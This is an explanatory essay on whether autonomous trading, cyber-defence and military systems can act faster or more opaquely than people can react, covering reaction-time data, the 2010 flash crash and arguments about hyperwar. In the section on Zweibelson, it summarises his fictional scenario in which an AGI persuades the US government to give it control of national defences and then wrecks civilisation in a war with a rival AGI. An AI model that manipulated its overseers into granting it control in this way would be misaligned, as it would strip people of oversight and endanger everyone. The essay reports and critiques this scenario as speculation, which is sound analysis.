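# Could autonomous information and communication systems become too fast and complex for people to react to?

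## What does it mean to be too fast or too complex for people to react to?

Autonomous information and communication systems are programs and machines that collect, exchange and act on information without a person directing each step. They include trading programs, tools that attack and defend computer networks, and accounts that post and reply automatically on social media. They also include agents, which are programs that pursue a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions themselves, and which developers now often build on large language models. Some military theorists and computer scientists argue that contests between such systems will come to seem instantaneous and incomprehensible to people, so nobody will be able to intervene during one. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what "too fast" and "too complex" mean, and the argument often treats the two as the same thing.

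An attack on an office network might begin when an employee opens an infected attachment. The program inside finds a stored password on the laptop, tries it on other machines and gets into a file server. Meanwhile the company's security software has raised an alert about the laptop, and an analyst has started reading it. CrowdStrike (2026), a firm that sells protection against such intrusions, reports that the fastest intruder it observed in 2025 took 27 seconds to move from the first compromised machine to another in the same network, an interval known as breakout time. An ordinary reader gets through about a hundred words in 27 seconds, so the analyst may know which laptop the alert is about but has probably not decided whether it is a false alarm.

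An information space consists of the connected networks, data, media and users through which people and programs produce, move and act on information. Laptops, servers, passwords, alerts and analysts can all be part of the same information space. The term is broader than "network" because it covers what people read and do as well as the equipment.

Information and communication systems are often described as *integrated* and *distributed*. Integrated systems feed each other directly, so the output of one becomes the input of the next without a person transferring it, and a disturbance spreads faster. For example, if a company lets one login open its mail, files and payroll, an intruder with that login can reach all three. Distributed systems spread their data, computing and decisions over many machines, often with different owners. Nobody can see or stop the whole from one place, so people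 need longer to find and reach a disturbance. Financial markets are an example. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) points out that markets have no real-time controller, which leaves regulators to rely on choosing the trading rules well. The layout of a network can also change quickly. *Complexity and Emergence in Ultra-Tactical Cyberspace Operations* (Caton, 2013), a paper for a NATO conference on cyber conflict, describes nodes that can appear and vanish within fractions of a millisecond.

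### Human and machine time scales

The shortest human time span that matters here is the one within which two events seem to happen together, usually given as about 100 milliseconds. One common source for this figure is a model by Card, Moran and Newell, which treats perception as a processor with a cycle time. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto (1997) give that cycle as 100 milliseconds, with a range of 50 to 200, and shorter for a stronger stimulus. According to Calvin University's course page *Human Abilities*, two similar events within one cycle tend to fuse, as the frames of a film do, and a computer that responds within a cycle seems to respond instantly.

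This is a rule of thumb, and psychologists still argue about its basis. *What Happens in a Moment* (Elliott and Giersch, 2016) traces an older idea of a "psychological moment" of 50 to 60 milliseconds, and reports evidence that people process some events within it one after another. The review *New methods for oscillation analyses push new theories of discrete cognition* uses windows of roughly 100 to 200 milliseconds, and notes that perception in slices is hard to reconcile with people's continuous experience of the world. People dragging an object across a touchscreen can notice a lag of about 10 milliseconds. So 100 milliseconds is roughly the point at which a response stops feeling immediate in ordinary use, not the shortest delay a person can perceive.

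Responding takes longer. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, asked 1,469 New Zealand adults to press a button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The average response took 231 milliseconds, or 213 after correcting for delays in the monitor and mouse. Subtracting the time each person needed to move a finger gave an estimate of 131 milliseconds for detecting the target. (Caton's figure of 25 milliseconds for the page in front of a reader to pass from retina to frontal lobe looks low by comparison.) Averages in the other large studies that Woods and colleagues list range from 233 to nearly 400 milliseconds, though slow equipment may explain some of the spread. All these figures are close to the minimum, because the volunteers had practised, knew exactly what would appear and had only one button to press.

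Writers on fast machines often quote a figure of 650 milliseconds for a chess grandmaster. Johnson and colleagues, citing a 1995 book on how chess players think, give it as the time she takes to realise that her king is in checkmate. Caton defines it more loosely as the time to discern danger from an opponent's move, and uses it as the approximate threshold of what he calls the "ultra-tactical" realm, where operations run faster than thought. Both definitions cover the time an expert needs to recognise a kind of position she knows very well, but not the time to find a reply and make it. For noticing a cue and physically reacting, Johnson and colleagues allow about a second at the quickest in many areas of activity.

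Most decisions about an intrusion or a conflict take far longer than a second, because somebody has to investigate and somebody else often has to give permission. Caton places intelligence assessment and the development of courses of action at the slow end of his scale, with policy slower still, but gives no times for them. Hacklido's *The 29-Minute Breakout* (2026), a post on a security blog, describes the security industry's "1-10-60" rule as one minute to detect an intrusion, ten to investigate it and sixty to remedy it. These times are targets, and real teams' times may differ. A step that needs a lawyer, a minister or a foreign partner can take days.

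The table sets some of these figures beside machine and network times.

| Event | Approximate time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A processor carries out a basic step | nanoseconds (billionths of a second) | Caton |
| A trading chip prepares a trade | 740 nanoseconds | Johnson and colleagues |
| A share price falls by 14% | 25 milliseconds | Johnson and colleagues |
| Light travels once round the equator | 130 milliseconds | Caton |
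| A person presses a button at an expected signal | 231 milliseconds | Woods and colleagues |
| A person blinks | 350 milliseconds | Caton |
| A grandmaster sees that she is in checkmate | 650 milliseconds | Johnson and colleagues |
| An intruder reaches a second machine (fastest case) | 27 seconds | CrowdStrike |
| A security team investigates an intrusion (target) | 10 minutes | Hacklido |

The chip is about 300,000 times faster than the button press. Distance causes the one machine delay that engineers can do little about. Light takes 130 milliseconds to circle the Earth, more than half a human reaction time, and signals in glass fibre travel about a third slower. An attack that has to send messages back and forth across an ocean is therefore slow by computer standards, though it may still be over within a second or two. Traders pay a great deal to shorten this delay slightly. Johnson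 and colleagues mention a transatlantic cable, then under construction, that was meant to save 5 milliseconds.

### Latency, volume and intelligibility

Speed is only one of the things that can keep people from understanding what a system does. An event can be over in a microsecond and still be understandable the next morning. Caton's conclusion that cyber operations happen mostly below the realm that humans can comprehend therefore does not follow from the fact that processors work in nanoseconds.

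A system can exceed human limits on latency, volume or intelligibility while staying well within them on the other two. *Latency* is the delay between an event and the response to it. *Volume* is the number of events someone would have to examine per unit of time. *Intelligibility* is how well a person can work out, within a stated time, what a system is doing and why.

The falling share price in the table is an example of the latency problem. On 4 November 2009, a stock with the ticker ABK fell 14% in 25 milliseconds, through 20 successive downward ticks, which was too fast for any human trader to react. Anyone can read the prices afterwards and see what happened, but explaining why is harder. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that telling rival explanations apart may require data on who traded. The programs involved may not be hard to understand individually. The same researchers reason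 that an algorithm that has to run in well under a second must be relatively simple and can't use much memory of past prices. Extreme speed therefore limits a program's internal complexity to some extent, though better hardware presumably loosens that limit.

People can fall behind simply because there are too many events to examine, even when each one is easy to judge and not urgent. Suppose a bank's software flags 12,000 odd logins a day, a clerk needs three minutes to check each one, and none will do harm for two days. One clerk can check 160 in an eight-hour day, so the bank needs 75 clerks. With only ten, the backlog grows by 10,400 logins a day. In general, the number of people required is *rt/h*, where *r* is the number of events a day, *t* is the time needed to examine each one, and *h* is the length of the working day.

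In correspondence chess, only intelligibility fails. A player considers one move at a time on one board, and may have days to do it. Even so, the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge argues that people stopped being able to make sense of the best computer play around 2020, after two decades of losing to machines whose moves they still understood. That is a commentator's opinion and probably too strong, since a good player with an engine and a few hours can often work out what a strange move was for. But a move that is intelligible after four hours of analysis may be unintelligible in the five minutes a tournament player can spend on it, so the definition needs to specify how much time people have.

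These problems also need different remedies. Hiring more clerks solves the bank's problem but would not help people react to a 25-millisecond crash. A forced pause in trading would give people time to look at the falling share, but a pause would not help them understand a chess move.

### When a person can still intervene

What people need is enough time relative to the harm. The intervention window, *W*, is the time between the start of a harmful process and the point at which the harm can no longer be prevented or undone. Within it somebody has to detect the process (*D*), understand it (*U*), choose a response (*C*) and act (*A*). Useful intervention requires

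**D + U + C + A ≤ W**

Suppose a security team takes 5 minutes to detect an intrusion, 10 to understand it, 15 to choose a response and get it approved, and 10 to carry it out, for a total of 40 minutes. CrowdStrike put the average breakout time for criminal intrusions in 2025, the time an intruder takes to move from the first machine to another, at 29 minutes. At that speed, the team would be 11 minutes too late to keep the intruder on the first machine. If the aim is instead to prevent harm that takes two days to become irreversible, the same team has more than 47 hours to spare.

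Instantaneous detection would cut the total to 35 minutes, which is still too slow for a 29-minute window. If managers authorize analysts in advance to disconnect any suspicious laptop, and this cuts the decision from 15 minutes to 4, the team finishes just in time. When the window is 27 seconds, each of the four stages takes too long by itself, so cutting minutes from them would not help.

The condition is a simplification, because stages overlap and a team that misunderstands what it sees has to go back and start again. The three limits also affect different terms. A fast process has a small *W*. A high volume of alerts increases *D*, because the one that matters sits in a queue. Poor intelligibility lengthens *U*, perhaps indefinitely, so even a window of weeks may be too short.

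*W* depends on the harm. A company with good backups can restore a deleted file a week later, but nobody can recall a stolen one. Breakout time is only a stand-in for *W*. A team that has lost the first machine may still stop the intruder before anything valuable is stolen, or it may already be too late. SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) mentions one intrusion in which data began to flow out within four minutes of the first access.

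People can sometimes undo an automated action that was too fast for them to stop. *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2013), the published version of their trading paper, describes a regime in which humans "lose the ability to intervene in real time", but later intervention can still be useful. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and some trades went through at a penny or less. Caton notes that formal intervention after the market closed cancelled most of the trades at absurd prices. People had hours to undo those trades, far longer than the crash itself lasted.

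### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and lawyers use three phrases, familiar from the debate over autonomous weapons, to describe a person's role in an automated process. A person *in the loop* must approve each action. In the office network, the security software would wait for the analyst's approval before disconnecting the laptop. A person *on the loop* can watch and veto, so the software might warn that it will disconnect the laptop in sixty seconds unless the analyst objects. A person *out of the loop* has no role while the system acts, so the software would disconnect the laptop at once and file a report.

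With the analyst in the loop, the company's own software cannot act too fast for her because it waits for her decision. The intruder keeps going in the meantime, so all of her 40 minutes count against the window. With the analyst on the loop, the condition also applies to her veto. She has sixty seconds to stop a mistaken disconnection before it happens, so if she needs fifteen minutes just to notice and understand an event, she cannot use the veto in time. How well people supervise such systems in practice is a further question. With the analyst out of the loop, people make their decisions either beforehand, when they set what the software may do, or afterward, when they repair the results.

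When software acts too fast for people to react, the harm depends on the action. If it wrongly disconnects an employee's laptop, the employee loses an hour before somebody reconnects it. But if it strikes back at the machine an attack seems to come from, and that machine belongs to a hospital, no one may be able to repair the damage in time.

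## Who has argued that machine conflict will outrun human understanding, and why?

The idea that a machine might do its damage before anyone understands it is older than computer networks. Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), presented it at a scientific meeting in Chicago in December 1959. About four decades later, military writers extended it to machines that fight other machines and to rivals who find it too risky to wait for a human decision. Some have since described wars that people might not even notice.

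### Criticism that comes too late

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that people might understand a machine too late for their criticism of it to matter. He was answering the popular assumption that people can always step in and change a machine's course, because nothing comes out of it that somebody has not put in. Wiener granted that people may be able to comprehend the behaviour of any machine they can build. But doing so might take longer than the machine needs to finish its task, perhaps even years or generations.

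Wiener's main example was an IBM checkers program that could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training. The program gave numerical weights to features of a position, such as the number of pieces and their mobility, and from time to time adjusted the weights to fit the record of games won and lost. The programmer chose the features and wrote the learning procedure but could not foresee the program's tactics. Wiener concluded that when machines are programmed this way, their designers and operators do not really understand many of the steps that lead to the machines' decisions.

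An off switch does not solve the problem, because an operator who cannot keep pace with the data a machine is working on may not know when to turn it off until it is too late. People correct their actions by watching the effects. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may work well but who cannot stand because he cannot sense where his limbs are. In the condition D + U + C + A ≤ W, a switch within easy reach shortens only A, the time needed to act.

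This problem doesn't require machines that act in milliseconds. Wiener also described a bottle factory, programmed for maximum production, whose owner is bankrupted by unsold stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have halted the machines at any time in those six months if he had known about the stock.

Wiener wanted human understanding to develop in step with the performance of machines. When a machine's action is too fast and irrevocable to interrupt, he advised, people should be quite sure beforehand that the purpose they put into the machine is the one they really want. He was thinking partly of nuclear war. He thought learning machines might well come to control the launch of nuclear weapons, and that they would have to train on war games because humanity would probably not survive enough real wars to train them. If the game's rules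 for winning did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win under those rules even as it destroyed the country.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, published a refutation in the same journal, *Science*, that September. Its central claim, reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, is that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Two years later, in *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In draft comments on an earlier and calmer paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, that his fears had proved largely unjustified, and that his followers were blaming computers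 for human failings.

Samuel had a good case that machines have no purposes of their own, at least for the programs of 1960. But Wiener's point about timing does not depend on the machine having a will. The bottle factory's owner goes bankrupt because the factory carries out his instruction to the letter. In 1981 Samuel even said that computers were a million times faster than the brain, which concedes Wiener's starting point. His historical argument is stronger, because after two decades computers had done far more good than harm. However, as he noted himself, people had mostly used them to store and process information, so the record was little evidence about machines that act irrevocably against an opponent.

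In the debate over autonomous weapons, Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018) argues, much as Samuel did, that whoever installs a targeting rule makes the real decision and the machine merely executes it. That may be a fair way to assign responsibility, but it also means that the person decides before knowing the circumstances in which the machine will fire.

### Weapons too fast, small and numerous to direct

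Wiener wrote mostly about one machine and its owner. In *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, Thomas Adams (2001) applied the problem to whole armies, arguing that coming weapons would be too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct. The article appeared in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College. The journal lists the same title again in a 2011 issue, so a reader who sees it cited as Adams (2011) may think the forecast is ten years newer than it is.

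Adams described how warfare gradually left what another theorist, Robert Bunker, had called "human space", the battlefield that human senses can take in. For most of history soldiers threw things at enemies they could see and hear, and gunpowder weapons were a better way of doing the same thing. With radar, crews began to fire at green images on a screen. Cruise missiles then flew missions that had once needed a pilot. The Phalanx, a gun that defends warships at close range, can search for an incoming missile, track it and shoot it down without a person taking part.

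The number of weapons matters separately from their speed, just as the number of odd logins mattered at the bank. If a thousand small drones each needed one ten-second decision a minute, they would keep about 167 people constantly busy, and a drone in combat cannot wait two days for a decision.

Adams did not welcome the prospect. In a passage that Quillette quotes, he wrote that robotic weapons were leading to "a place where we may not want to go", and that people probably could not avoid going there. Wiener had warned owners about machines they could at least decide not to buy, but the Quillette essayist explains why an army may not have that choice. A person who must approve each shot needs time to read a display and press a button, so human approval works only if the war is slow enough that no one faces too many decisions at once. An enemy has no reason to slow down, so countries that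 insist on human approval risk losing their next war.

Some of the plans that Adams cited proved to be poor predictions. In 2000 a US Senate committee set a goal that one third of American ground combat vehicles should be uncrewed by 2015, but that year they still carried crews. However, the Phalanx, which can fire automatically, was already in service when he wrote, and the Quillette essayist points out that the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems also have an automatic firing mode. Armed forces have evidently been willing to let machines decide to fire when people would be too slow to stop a missile. These systems have a narrow defensive job, though, and their crews choose when to switch them to automatic.

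### Responses that follow from an earlier design

Planners usually divide military activity into strategic, operational and tactical levels. Caton added an "ultra-tactical" level below these, where events move faster than human thought. In his account, what people can draw on to respond differs by level. At the strategic level, governments base deterrence on existing policy. At the operational level, staffs plan from doctrine, and at the tactical level, units in contact with an opponent use rehearsed techniques and procedures. At the ultra-tactical level, people have no time to think, so any response must be designed in advance.

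This leaves no choice but to follow Wiener's advice and settle the purpose beforehand, but Caton explained why that is hard. Designers have to guess what may happen, and they build their own biases into the guess. The network also keeps changing after they have finished.

He worried in particular that automated defences might be unable to tell an attack from emergent behaviour, patterns that arise when many programs interact and that none of their designers intended. Suppose a software company sends out a faulty update, and a hundred thousand computers start contacting the same server at once. The server's defences classify this as an attack and block the computers. Defences on the other networks detect that their machines have lost contact, classify that as an attack too, and start blocking connections in turn, even though every program has followed its design and there is no attacker.

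Caton drew on the work of Didier Sornette, who studies extreme events in complex systems. A "black swan", in this usage, is an extreme event that is statistically expected but can't be predicted individually. A "dragon-king" is an extreme event with a different mechanism from the smaller events around it. It can form when very similar parts of a system are strongly linked, even without a large disturbance. Ordinary security measures may encourage dragon-kings, because standard desktops and intrusion detectors, along with automated responses, make the parts of a network more alike and their interactions more uniform.

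People usually manage complicated interactions best locally, where they can see what is going on, but tightly coupled processes, which pass a disturbance on before anyone can interrupt it, call for central control. An automated military network may combine complicated interactions with tight coupling, so Caton judged a centralised command system for automated cyber operations to be a high-risk venture.

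Cutting the military network off from the internet would not necessarily help. Caton sketched several possible futures. In "Self Inflicted", only the military uses automated defences, on its own separate networks. Outsiders cause none of the trouble, but he considered a dragon-king likely because the machines are so alike and so closely linked. In "Mixed Signals", everybody uses automated defences and the military relies fully on the internet, so the effects of military operations are difficult to tell from everything else. He also passed on computer scientist Enn Tyugu's warning that software agents might form unwanted coalitions.

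The only real case Caton described in detail was the flash crash of 2010, in which individually well-designed trading algorithms interacted badly. He gave no comparable example from a military network, and he presented his scenarios to explore what may happen rather than to predict what will.

Alexander Kott, a scientist at the US Army Research Laboratory, was more willing to accept the risk. In work published from about 2018, he argued that armies would be unable to rely on human cyber defenders on the battlefield. Enemy malware would get into the computers of vehicles and weapons, too few experts would be near the front to look after them all, and jammed communications would keep distant specialists from helping. Software agents on the devices would therefore have to find the malware, plan a response and carry it out.

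His argument depends less on speed than the others do, because a human defender who cannot reach an infected vehicle will lose even to slow malware. It is also narrower, since it concerns military equipment under attack and not an office network whose analysts have a working connection and a telephone. Caton's question remains, however, because an agent in a vehicle that has lost contact with its base cannot check with anyone whether a strange event is an attack.

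### Hyperwar and the battlefield singularity

In 2017, John Allen, a retired US Marine Corps general, and Amir Husain, who ran an AI company, extended the argument to war as a whole. In an article for the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*, they used an existing word, "hyperwar", for conflict that artificial intelligence drives and machines wage. That August, Husain told Fifth Domain, a publication on cyber warfare, that hyperwar uses machine autonomy to shrink the "OODA cycle" (observe, orient, decide, act) almost to nothing, until people can hardly stay in the loop in most places.

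The US Air Force officer John Boyd devised the OODA cycle (observe, orient, decide and act) to describe how opponents compete. Its steps correspond closely to detecting, understanding, choosing and acting in the condition for useful intervention, but Boyd was describing a race to complete them faster than an opponent. In an accident, the nature of the harm determines the intervention window *W*, whereas in a fight the opponent helps to determine it. If one side cuts its cycle from ten minutes to two seconds, the other may have only two seconds to respond, even though its own people and machines are no slower. This could explain why the outcome would be unavoidable, as Adams thinks it is.

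Husain expected the opening cyber attacks of a war to be faster and larger because machines could start and control them. He also thought the change could favour weaker countries, because an older fighter aircraft without a cockpit is not limited by what a pilot's body can withstand, and software that trains in simulation needs none of the expensive flying hours that give the United States much of its advantage. These are plausible guesses, and about aircraft he said only that outcomes "may change". He had a commercial interest in the subject and urged the government to spend more on AI.

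Husain expected people to keep deciding whether to begin hostilities, and commanders to keep supplying the intent. For the foreseeable future, he said, a person might still have to approve each use of force in peacetime and in small conflicts. He thought a force with too much human control would lose to a faster enemy, but that reducing control too far, too soon would put transparency and safety at risk. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, published by Marine Corps University Press, uses "hyperwar" more sweepingly, to describe a future in which human decisions may be almost entirely absent from the cycle.

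Chinese military writers have discussed a similar threshold as a battlefield "singularity", the point at which human minds can no longer keep up with the pace that machines set in combat. The American analyst Elsa Kania brought this discussion to English-speaking readers in 2017. The singularity is an expectation, and no army has reported reaching it. But if American and Chinese officers each read that the other side expects machines to take over the fast decisions, both have a reason to automate before they know whether it would help.

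### Wars that people might not notice

People in a hyperwar still know they are at war, but Ben Zweibelson, an American military theorist, has asked whether that will last. *Whale Songs of Wars Not Yet Waged* (Zweibelson, 2023) takes its title from Elon Musk's remark that human speech will sound to an advanced computer like the slow calls of whales.

Zweibelson started from the familiar positions in and on the loop. As machines improve, operators fall off the loop because they cannot keep up. His further positions, "behind" and "under" the loop, belong to a more distant future. A person behind the loop trails the system. A person under the loop is subject to the decisions of a superior intelligence, possibly as its tool or target.

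In *War Becoming Phantasmal*, Zweibelson (2024) called conflict beyond human awareness "phantasmal". People might be unable to detect such a war, detect it without being able to comprehend it, or take part without knowing. They might not know whether a machine was protecting them, imprisoning them or about to destroy them. He compared this to the premodern belief that gods decided battles, since in both cases people would live with a war whose course they neither control nor understand. Zweibelson allowed for the possibility that people will never understand the machine, whereas Wiener had supposed that they would sooner or later.

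Zweibelson (2026) gives the fullest picture in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, which opens with a fictional history. American and Chinese developers both build artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in every relevant field. The American system persuades the US government that only an AGI can stop a Chinese attack, and on 27 May 2030 it takes complete control of the country's defences. Within 12 hours the Chinese system concludes that it faces a near-certain threat and responds worldwide. The two systems destroy each other unseen. Within hours almost all advanced technology stops working, humanity is back to seventeenth-century conditions, and neither side is sure who won.

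In this story, governments have agreed to a rule that Wiener would have recognised, that no AGI may harm a human being. The two systems cannot harm people directly, so they wreck civilisation instead. The disaster depends on a slow human decision. The American system asks for control of the defences, and leaders who have years of experience with it agree, so they no longer have the power to intervene on 27 May. The story does not explain how two programs could disable nearly every advanced machine on Earth within hours.

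Zweibelson labels much of his work as speculation. He called the 2023 article a "thought piece", expected its changes to take longer than a decade or two, and described general AI as decades away "if ever possible". The 2024 article repeatedly uses "may" and "potentially". By February 2026 he expected strong AI within a decade or less, but he still called it theoretical and accepted that those who expect progress to stall might be right. He was less cautious about its consequences, stating as fact that its code would become alien and incomprehensible to engineers, which nobody can know about a system that does not exist.

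Zweibelson's present-day evidence is too weak to support his conclusions. In 2023 he retold a story in which Facebook's programmers shut down two chatbots that had invented a language the programmers could not follow, but he conceded that the story "might be overblown". Three years later he made a better point, that engineers cannot trace a decision by a modern AI system to particular numbers among its billions of parameters. This supports the claim that such systems are hard to understand from the inside, but it does not show that people would fail to notice a war between two of them, because people usually detect an attack by its effects.

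### The argument as numbered premises

None of these writers sets out the whole argument in one place. Put together from their work, it runs roughly as follows.

1. *Machines act faster than people.* This is an empirical premise. It is plainly true of single steps such as sending a message, placing a trade or firing a Phalanx. Whether it is true of a whole conflict, including the parts that need preparation, travel or political decisions, is a separate empirical question.
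2. *When many machines interact, people find their behaviour harder to understand than that of any one machine.* This is partly empirical, and the flash crash of 2010 is a real example. The stronger claim that people will be unable to understand it at all, even afterwards, is conjecture.
3. *A side that removes human delay gains an advantage over a rival that keeps it.* For missile defence this has good support, since a late shot is useless. For war in general it is conjecture, and critics object that the same haste could set off a "flash war", escalation between automated military systems that outpaces the people responsible for them.
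4. *Rivals will therefore remove the delay.* This is a prediction about governments and armed forces. It assumes that they notice the advantage, care about it more than the risk of losing control, and cannot agree to hold back.
5. *So people lose real-time control.* This is the conclusion, and it can be no more certain than the premises it needs.

The conclusion also assumes that the harm becomes irreversible before people can respond. After the flash crash, for instance, people could still cancel most of the absurd trades they had been too slow to stop. Of the writers above, Wiener is the most explicit about this condition, since he worried about actions that were both fast and irrevocable.

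This conclusion does not depend on the premise about understanding, because even a simple machine can be too fast to stop. Complexity matters for the more ambitious claim, which has the weakest evidence, that people will be unable to work out what happened or even to see that a war is going on.

A process can also keep a person formally in the loop after that person has lost real-time control. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the US policy group ARI, describes an operator who was nominally in control but in practice "functioned as a witness". The group also notes that too long a delay in American autonomous systems could give up an advantage in tempo.

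Armed forces have not yet removed human delay from all their operations. Watson (2026), in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, observes that even the most advanced precision weapons remain subject to deliberate targeting, established command authority, rules of engagement and legal review. People still deliberate before launching a hypersonic missile, even though it flies at more than five times the speed of sound.

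## What happened when trading programs competed faster than people could follow?

Stock exchanges record every trade, whereas armed forces publish little about how their automated systems behave against a live opponent, so markets are the best-documented case of programs competing faster than people can react. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) cites an estimate that algorithms accounted for 92% of US share trading volume in 2019. Some of these algorithms belong to high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very often and hold what they buy only briefly. The market events that people were too slow to stop lasted from a few milliseconds to 45 minutes, and people were too slow for different reasons.

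### Price jumps that last less than 1.5 seconds

Johnson and colleagues found ABK's 25-millisecond fall by searching share prices from 2006 to 2011, recorded to the millisecond on several exchanges. They counted a fall as a crash if the price ticked down at least ten times without ticking up and lost more than 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. A spike was a rise that met the equivalent conditions. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, or 12 to 15 per trading day across all the stocks.

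About ten times as many events lasted 100 to 200 milliseconds as lasted 900 to 1,000 milliseconds. The definition of an event may explain some of this, because a single upward tick is more likely to interrupt a longer run of falling prices.

Johnson and colleagues drew the link to human reaction times from the sizes of the events. Over longer periods, the sizes of price changes tend to follow a power law, in which doubling the size always divides the number of events by the same factor. Events longer than a second fitted this pattern well, but the fit broke down as the researchers added shorter events, at around 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for spikes. They interpret this as the point where people stop taking part and an "all-machine phase" begins. They suggest that people would respond sooner to a crash because most traders own shares and see a fall as dangerous.

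The match between the 650-millisecond figure for crashes and the one for a chess grandmaster probably means little, though Johnson and colleagues thought it remarkable. Woods and colleagues' volunteers pressed a button in 231 milliseconds, so a trader who is waiting for a fall and has already decided to sell can act well before 650 milliseconds, while one who has to think needs much longer. Johnson and colleagues also had to infer from timing alone whether people or programs were trading.

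Their proposed mechanism is crowding. In their model, *N* traders, human or machine, watch the last *m* price movements, each recorded as up or down, and follow whichever of their strategies has worked best recently. There are 2^(*m*+1) different strategies, so the number of strategies per trader is η = 2^(*m*+1)/*N*. If η is above 1, few traders follow the same strategy at the same time. If it is below 1, many traders end up in the same strategy by accident and push the price in the same direction. Since very fast programs use little memory of past prices, *m* is small for them and η falls below 1. The typical size of the price fluctuations, σ, is then

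**σ ≈ √N × √(1 − N/2^(m+1))** when η > 1, and

**σ ≥ (N/√3) × 2^(−(m+1)/2) × √(1 − 2^(−2(m+1)))** when η < 1 and each trader has two strategies.

When 1,000 traders look back over ten price movements, the market has 2,048 possible strategies, and σ is about 23 in the model's units. When they look back over only three, there are 16 strategies, with more than 60 traders for each, and σ is at least 144. σ is higher because traders with shorter memories act more alike, not because any of them has become more reckless.

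The model makes crowding a plausible cause of sudden jumps, but it leaves out most of how an exchange works, including the orders waiting to be filled. Henrichs and colleagues look for the cause in those orders.

They applied the same definition to 100 heavily traded US stocks in 2014 and 100 in 2021, and found 526 events in the first set and 1,461 in the second. A third of the 2021 events came on one day, 28 January, when 444 of the 492 events were in American Airlines. The market was in the middle of a short squeeze, in which investors who have bet against a share rush to buy it back as its price rises.

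Henrichs and colleagues attribute most events to a momentary shortage of orders. Suppose sellers offer 100 shares at $50 and no more until $50.50. Anyone who buys 300 at once moves the price by 1%, whether the buyer is a person or a program. In their data, large jumps tended to come with small trading volumes, and on average the gap between the best buying and selling prices began to widen before an event. Most events came just after the market opened at 9:30 or closed at 4:00, when traders cancel many orders. In an earlier study of 2007 and 2008, the same group found that single large orders had set off 60% of the events. An exchange may fill one large order from many small ones and record each as a separate trade, so what looks like ten programs reacting to one another may be a single purchase.

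Henrichs and colleagues conclude that interactions among algorithms, or between algorithms and people, do not appear to be responsible for these events. Their evidence is too thin to support that conclusion, because they had no full record of the waiting orders or of who placed them. They blame a shortage of waiting orders, while allowing for other mechanisms, but programs may cause that shortage by canceling orders in response to one another. Both groups agree that these events are too short for people to stop. It is much less certain that machines form a separate ecology below 650 milliseconds.

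### The crash of 6 May 2010

The flash crash of 2010 lasted long enough for people to watch it happen. Bart Chilton, a commissioner at the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that worsening economic news from Europe had unsettled markets all day. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the CFTC, states that the main US share indices were already down more than 4% that afternoon when they fell another 5 to 6% within minutes.

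At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index), worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against losses on shares it already owned. Mother Jones (2010) names the seller as Waddell & Reed of Kansas. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* points out that the company could have managed the sale itself or handed it to a broker, but it used an algorithm. Each minute, the algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

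Trading volume can be high even when few people want to buy. If 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, an algorithm set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume offers 1,800 in the next. If other programs then pass the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 60,000, the algorithm offers 5,400, even though no new buyer has appeared.

At first there were enough buyers. *The Flash Crash*, a 2017 *Journal of Finance* paper by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, reproduces the regulators' account of who they were: high-frequency traders, investors who wanted to keep the contracts, and arbitrageurs, who profit from small price differences between markets. The arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the fall from the futures market to the share market. Between 2:41 and 2:44, S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the same index both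 fell by about 3%, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

The high-frequency traders bought contracts to resell them. Kirilenko and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 accounts by their trading behaviour and identified 16 as high-frequency traders. Together, these 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts, or about 6,000 with the slower market makers included, far fewer than the roughly 35,000 the algorithm sold by 2:45. The high-frequency traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts, and the price fell further. Then, at about 2:45, they began reselling contracts to one another, which the regulators compared to passing a hot potato.

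By 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. In *Testimony of Terrence A. Duffy*, Duffy (2010) gave Congress the futures exchange's account of the last moments. The price fell 12.75 points, or about 1.2%, in roughly half a second, on sales of only 1,100 contracts. Part of the fall came from stop orders, standing instructions to sell once the price drops to a certain level. One stop order for 150 contracts pushed the price from 1,062 to 1,058.25, which set off another for 150 that pushed it to 1,056.

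The exchange's software then paused the market for five seconds. Nobody could trade, but people and programs could still place, change or cancel orders. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and within three minutes the price had climbed to 1,097.

Trading in individual shares did not pause in this way across all markets, and many shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 prices. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

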